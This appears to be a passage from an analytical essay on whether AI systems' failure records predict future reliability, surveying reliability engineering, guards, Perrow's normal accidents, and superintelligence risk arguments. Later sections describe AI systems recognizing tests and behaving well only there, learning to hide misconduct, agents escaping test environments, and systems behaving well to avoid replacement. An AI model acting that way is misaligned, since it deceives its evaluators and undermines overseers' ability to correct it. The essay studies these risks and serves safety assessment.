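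A company could build such a list from its own release history by recording each reuse when it decides on it and adding the outcome later. If it compiled the list afterwards from memory, it would probably leave out the uneventful reuses. If 300 comparable reuses had caused no serious failure, the 3/T rule would put the rate at no more than about 1% per reuse.

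## Positions on how far failure records transfer

Anyone deciding whether to trust a changed system has to rely on general arguments about when a record transfers, because there is no count of how often reuse has gone well or badly. Reliability engineers, sociologists, military analysts and AI safety researchers have proposed five main positions. None of these positions uses the five steps from a record to a forecast, so the table below is an interpretation of what each implies about the steps.

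| Position | Later time | New version | New setting | New kind of machine | One machine to many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established methods work once engineers redefine their terms | Yes, while conditions hold | After retesting | After retesting | The methods transfer, but the rates do not | Only with data on joint failures |
| A record needs evidence about design | Yes, for modest claims | If engineers understand the change | If they can show the settings are similar | Rarely | If independent guards limit the damage |
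| Complex, tightly coupled systems have accidents that nobody can foresee | For the parts, not the whole | For the parts, not the whole | For the parts, not the whole | No | No |
| Past AI failures show a trend | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capable AI stops behaving as its record suggests | Only while it cannot recognize tests | Not after a large gain in ability | Not from tests to real use | No | No |

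### Established methods with new definitions

Pan and colleagues think that reliability engineers can start assessing AI systems with existing statistical methods, though some terms need new meanings. Stress on an AI agent, unlike the weight or wind on a bridge, may be a reworded request, a changed collection of documents or malicious text. Repair may mean retraining the model or tightening the checks on its actions. Once engineers have settled what counts as failure, repair and exposure, they can apply the usual accelerated tests and reliability growth models.

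Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, also keep the wording of the standard definition of reliability, including the stated conditions, but widen the function that the system has to perform. For a conventional AI system the function is accurate prediction, and for a text generator it is trustworthy content. For an agent it includes planning, adapting and dealing safely with people and other agents in open-ended environments. This last function fits the definition badly, because nobody can state the conditions of an open-ended environment in advance. An operator can narrow the claim, for example to refunds under $500, but the narrower claim doesn't cover the agent's other work.

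Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton study of agent reliability, defend a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, partly because organizations adopt new tools slowly where mistakes are dangerous. This would leave time for ordinary safety engineering, such as monitoring, fail-safes and limited permissions. But they do not assume that a good record carries over to a new setting. One of their examples is a sepsis-detection tool from the hospital software company Epic, which seemed accurate in the company's own validation but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Their optimism depends on people learning from experience in each setting, so it would be less justified if companies adopted agents much faster than they could learn.

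Pan and colleagues' own rules create a difficulty for their position. They want engineers to document every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects, because the change may invalidate earlier evidence. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 requests a week and its operator wants to claim at most one failure in 10,000. The 3/T rule requires 30,000 requests without a failure, which takes 15 weeks. If a tool changes every week and none of the old record counts, the operator can never claim better than one failure in about 670 requests.

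An agent can also change when nobody updates it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that an agent that retains information between sessions may stop behaving as it did when it was approved. It recommends that developers save checkpoints of the agent's memory so they can restore an earlier one, and that cloud platforms clear each session's state when it ends. Clearing the state also makes forecasting easier, because sessions that all start from the same state are repeated trials of one system. An agent that remembers everything is a slightly different system each day, so even a forecast for next week requires evidence that the differences do not matter.

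Pan and colleagues propose treating each change as a repair, recording the version, and comparing failure rates before and after. They would do the same for systems that improve themselves, and would add independent tests of every update the system keeps and human confirmation of the important ones. Conservative Bayesian inference could give the old record some weight, so the operator would not have to start from zero each week. This approach is good for small changes but weaker for a system that alters how it makes later improvements, because the assessor has less reason to think the next update will resemble the last.

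The claim that the old methods carry over to agents can be tested in principle. If engineers had logs linking each agent failure to the version, the tools and the amount of use, they could check growth models against later failures, as Zhao and colleagues did with Waymo's disengagements. Forecasts that stayed poor even after recalibration would count against the claim. Pan and colleagues say that no repository yet holds the necessary field data, so the claim is still mostly untested for agents.

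### Evidence about design and guards

Littlewood and Strigini are more doubtful about using one product's record to predict another's. They ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. The same company might build both with the same tools, but there is no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are, or how similar their problems or development processes are. An assessor who applies the first system's record to the second therefore has to guess how much of it is relevant.

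They therefore want evidence about how engineers built the system as well as how it has behaved. Making only small changes to a trusted design helps, as do simple designs and safety monitors that are as independent as possible of the main controls, but none of this is enough to support the strictest claims. An assessor can be more confident when a developer has a good history and its new product passes a long test than with either alone, but in their view not dramatically more.

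Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) extend this approach to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Assuring conventional critical software requires an almost complete understanding of how it works, which they consider infeasible for learned components. They would instead minimize trust in those components by surrounding them with guards, which are simpler systems that check the components' actions and can intervene. The safety template by Bloomfield and colleagues has separate guards for the environment, the machine's health and its behaviour.

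The template also requires developers to look for "defeaters", or reasons why a safety claim may fail. Suppose an operator claims that its delivery robots are safe on steep streets because they have worked 20 million hours without an injury. A report of a robot rolling into someone on a hill would be evidence that the claim is false. Discovering that nearly all the hours were on flat streets would remove the reason for believing the claim, without showing that it is false. A failure log is likely to contain the first kind of evidence, but somebody has to search for the second kind.

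Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in a later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, that trying to make the AI itself trustworthy provides little credible assurance. They say that language models have huge numbers of rare defects. If a model had a million defects, each affecting one request in 10 billion, together they would cause one failure in 10,000 requests, and finding and correcting a hundred of them would lower the failure rate by only 0.01%. An external check can stop the effects of many defects without anyone identifying the defects.

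A guard's benefit depends on how often it fails at the same time as the AI. As with Butler and Finelli's redundant programs, measuring this on the road takes as long as testing the whole driverless car.

Engineers can save time by testing the guard separately. They can give it thousands of dangerous choices in simulation, but these must resemble the planner's real mistakes. If the guard is a simple conventional program, they may also be able to prove that it always stops the car when an obstacle comes within a certain distance, as long as the sensors report the obstacle.

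The position is most vulnerable when a guard itself needs AI to perceive its surroundings, because the guard and the planner could then overlook the same pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard may need such AI, and they recommend AI checkers that are both different from the main system and demonstrably more reliable. Those two requirements may conflict. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate language models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them.

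*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) argues that the general principles of defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection best known from nuclear power, are useful for the most advanced AI. However, it argues that many of the specific measures do not transfer well, because AI systems can fail in much more varied ways than reactors. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also recommends several layers but says they are unlikely to be enough on their own, because they focus on accidents and malfunctions.

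Littlewood and Strigini's best reply is to design the surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be extraordinarily dependable. A 20-kilogram delivery robot that moves at walking pace can make many mistakes without killing anyone. A mechanical limit on its speed does not depend on what the software perceives, so the operator can rely on it even after a software update. This solution is much less useful for a motorway vehicle, or for an agent that needs broad permissions to do its job.

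The position would be hard to defend if well-guarded systems with strong design evidence failed in service as often as others with the same test results. It would also be somewhat weaker if failure records alone proved to be good predictors. Waymo's Atlanta results are slight evidence that they are, since its crash rate in other cities predicted the Atlanta rate well without any information about the software's design. However, that forecast concerned injury crashes, which are far more common than the failures that worried Littlewood and Strigini.

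### Accidents that the parts do not foretell

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however reliable their parts are. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so one event leads quickly to the next and leaves little time to intervene.

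His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Somebody had left valves closed on the backup water supply. A relief valve then stuck open, while a light on the control panel made it look closed. The operators misunderstood the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. Each of these problems was manageable alone, but together they damaged the reactor core.

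Records of parts may not reveal such combinations. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 166 million possible combinations of three. Suppose one in a million of these is dangerous, or about 166 in total, and each part is out of order 1% of the time, independently of the rest. Engineers could learn the 1% from maintenance logs, but the logs would not show which 166 combinations are dangerous. The plant would still spend about an hour and a half a year with all three parts of some dangerous combination out of order. Even adding a safety device can create a new way to fail, because it would form another 499,500 combinations of three with the existing parts.

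AI systems can fail without any part appearing faulty. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. Its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The search worked, the text was clear and the technician did as instructed, so separate logs of each step might show no failure. Lin and Zhang warn that an unnoticed memory error in a computer can corrupt a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and cause systematic mistakes several layers above the hardware.

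Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, applied Perrow's theory to them in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Battle adds an enemy trying to create conditions the designers did not expect, as Parnas had pointed out about missile defence. Scharre was particularly concerned about how much damage a weapon could do before a person stopped it. When one soldier misidentifies a target, others may not make the same mistake, but a fleet of weapons that share a flaw may all attack the wrong targets before anyone understands what is happening. A long record of one weapon working well would provide little reassurance about this risk.

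Researchers who study high-reliability organizations challenge the idea that such accidents are inevitable. Starting in the 1980s, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organizations that did dangerous, complicated work with remarkably few accidents, including the crews of American aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they credited the carriers' performance to continual training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let people override the usual hierarchy. Even the most junior sailor on deck was expected to halt flight operations if they saw a danger.

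If they are right, a good record reflects both the machine and its operators. A company that buys a fleet of robots with an excellent record does not necessarily acquire the habits of the staff who looked after them. The finding is also less reassuring about machines meant to work without people, because people noticed unexpected events and improvised.

Perrow's supporters can also question whether the good records are as good as they look. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear war, but he found many close calls that a count of such wars would leave out. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear for a saboteur and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that warning into an order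 for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the history better.

Critics complain that no evidence could refute Perrow, because his supporters can say of any accident-free system that it has been lucky or is not really complex. The criticism is fair unless somebody classifies the systems before looking at their accidents. Perrow did classify some, and he counted aircraft among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet fatal airline accidents have become far rarer per flight since 1984. This decline is strong evidence against a fixed, irreducible accident rate, but weaker evidence against his claim about prediction, because refuting that claim would require showing that the remaining accidents had been predictable from records of the parts.

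### Extrapolating from past AI failures

In *Predicting Future AI Failures from Historic Examples* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reviews reported AI failures from several decades and predicts that future ones will become steadily more frequent and more serious. He observes that a system designed to do a particular thing will eventually fail to do it. He also warns that a single failure of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, could be a catastrophe that nobody could recover from.

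His argument depends on a trend across all AI, so it requires all five steps. He puts a chatbot's offensive remarks and a car's fatal crash in the same series, and he expects that series to continue through systems that nobody has built. His is the least cautious use of a failure record among the five positions.

The difficulty is that reports can multiply without AI becoming less reliable. The number of reported failures is

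reports = amount of use × failures per use × share of failures reported.

Suppose reports increase from 10 a year to 100, while use increases twentyfold and people become twice as likely to report a failure. If the failure rate had stayed the same, there would have been 10 × 20 × 2 = 400 reports. There were only 100, so the failure rate fell by three-quarters. In a real case, Waymo's implied total of injury crashes rose by about half in the first six months of 2026, but its crash rate per mile hardly changed.

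The worst reported failure can also become more serious for the same reason. Pan and colleagues say that the severity of agents' failures often has a heavy tail, meaning that most do little harm but a few are catastrophic. Suppose one failure in 10 costs more than $10,000, one in 100 more than $100,000, and one in 1,000 more than $1 million. The worst of ten reported failures would typically cost somewhat over $10,000, and the worst of a thousand over $1 million. The largest recorded loss would rise a hundredfold even if no individual failure became more likely to be severe.

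Yampolskiy could reply that society suffers the total harm, whatever the rate, and that the number of victims rises if use grows faster than the failure rate falls. This is a reasonable defence of his prediction about frequency. Companies are also giving AI systems more authority, which could make each failure worse. But the forecast then depends mainly on evidence about how fast use and authority will grow, which a list of past failures does not contain.

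The reply also does not extend to superintelligence. No past AI failure was an unrecoverable catastrophe, so there are no such events to extrapolate from. Yampolskiy's warning may still be right, but it has to rest on arguments about what a superintelligent system could do.

If the number of serious failures kept falling while use grew and reporting rules stayed the same, that would count against his prediction. Voluntary databases cannot establish this, because a fall might only reflect less press coverage. Establishing it would require compulsory reports with a fixed threshold, like those that American telephone companies had to file on large outages in the 1990s.

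### When past behaviour is no longer a sample

Every statistical forecast based on a record assumes that past and future behaviour come from the same process, or from processes whose differences the forecaster can estimate. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that this assumption will not hold for AI much more capable than people.

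Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train an AI until it behaves acceptably rather than designing its goals, and so do not know what it will pursue when it has more options. In their view, people can learn from an AI's failures only while it is too weak to overpower them. The methods people use to control AI must then work on the first system strong enough to overpower them, because nobody will be left to correct the methods if they fail. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot retrieve for repair.

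A weak AI is like Ariane 4, whose trajectory could never reach the value that caused the failure on Ariane 5. An agent that cannot copy itself to another computer will have a perfect record of not doing so, but that record puts no upper limit on how often a more capable version would try.

A system that can recognize tests may also behave differently in them, even if its abilities do not change. Suppose an assessor runs 3,000 tests without seeing any misconduct. The 3/T rule gives an upper limit of one case in 1,000 tasks. If the system recognizes 99% of the tests and behaves well in those, only 30 tests have sampled its ordinary behaviour, and the limit rises to one in ten. If it recognizes all of them, the tests set no limit, and running more of the same kind will not help. The assessor usually does not know what percentage the system recognizes. Misconduct during a test still shows that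 the system will misbehave in at least some conditions.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, answered an earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that people must succeed on the first attempt where failure would be fatal, but argued that they can learn from earlier failures. He expected AI to improve gradually enough for weaker systems to show milder forms of the same problems, which researchers could study and use to test solutions. He conceded that nobody would have to act on these warnings, so companies could carry on without solving the problem.

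Events in 2026 support part of this view. Pan and colleagues cite reports by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Some of the tests had reduced or disabled the usual safeguards, and in some of the incidents, agents broke out of their test environments or affected real systems. People survived these failures of control, and noticed and investigated them within weeks. The incidents are evidence that warnings can occur, but not yet that developers will learn enough from them.

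Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the failures people catch are a biased sample. Developers correct the misconduct they detect, so the remaining misconduct is increasingly hard to detect, much as debugging first removes the faults that most often cause failures. Training that penalizes misconduct only when testers notice it may even teach a system to hide its misconduct. I think this is a strong reason not to treat a decline in detected incidents as proof of safety. But it does not show that researchers can learn nothing from the incidents they do detect, and Christiano's argument requires only that they can learn something.

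In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Christiano himself describes how the warnings might stop being useful. He imagines a society that depends on so many AI systems that it could not recover if they all failed together. Systems that had behaved well to avoid being replaced would no longer have that reason to do so. The failure would result from the number of systems in use, so the record of any one system, however long, would not predict it.

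Bloomfield and Rushby disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence should be the priority. They wrote in October 2025 that current technology was a long way from real intelligence, and that regulators should concentrate on systems only slightly more capable than those already available. But they also wrote that even a low probability of a threat to humanity's survival would require massive assurance, and that simple tests and safeguards inside a model would not provide it. The two sides disagree less about the value of a good test record for a system that could pose such a threat than about how likely such a system is.

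Researchers can investigate whether an agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test by comparing its misconduct in tests and in real use, on similar tasks and with monitoring it does not know about. If the two rates stayed close over several generations of models, researchers would have less reason to distrust test records. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about much more capable systems is harder to check. Accurate forecasts across large gains in ability would make a sudden break less plausible, but Yudkowsky and Soares could accept them all, because none would concern a system strong enough to overpower people. Christiano's view is easier to refute while people can still respond. A severe loss of control with no milder precursor would count against it, as would the same small failures recurring in successively stronger systems after developers had tried to correct them.
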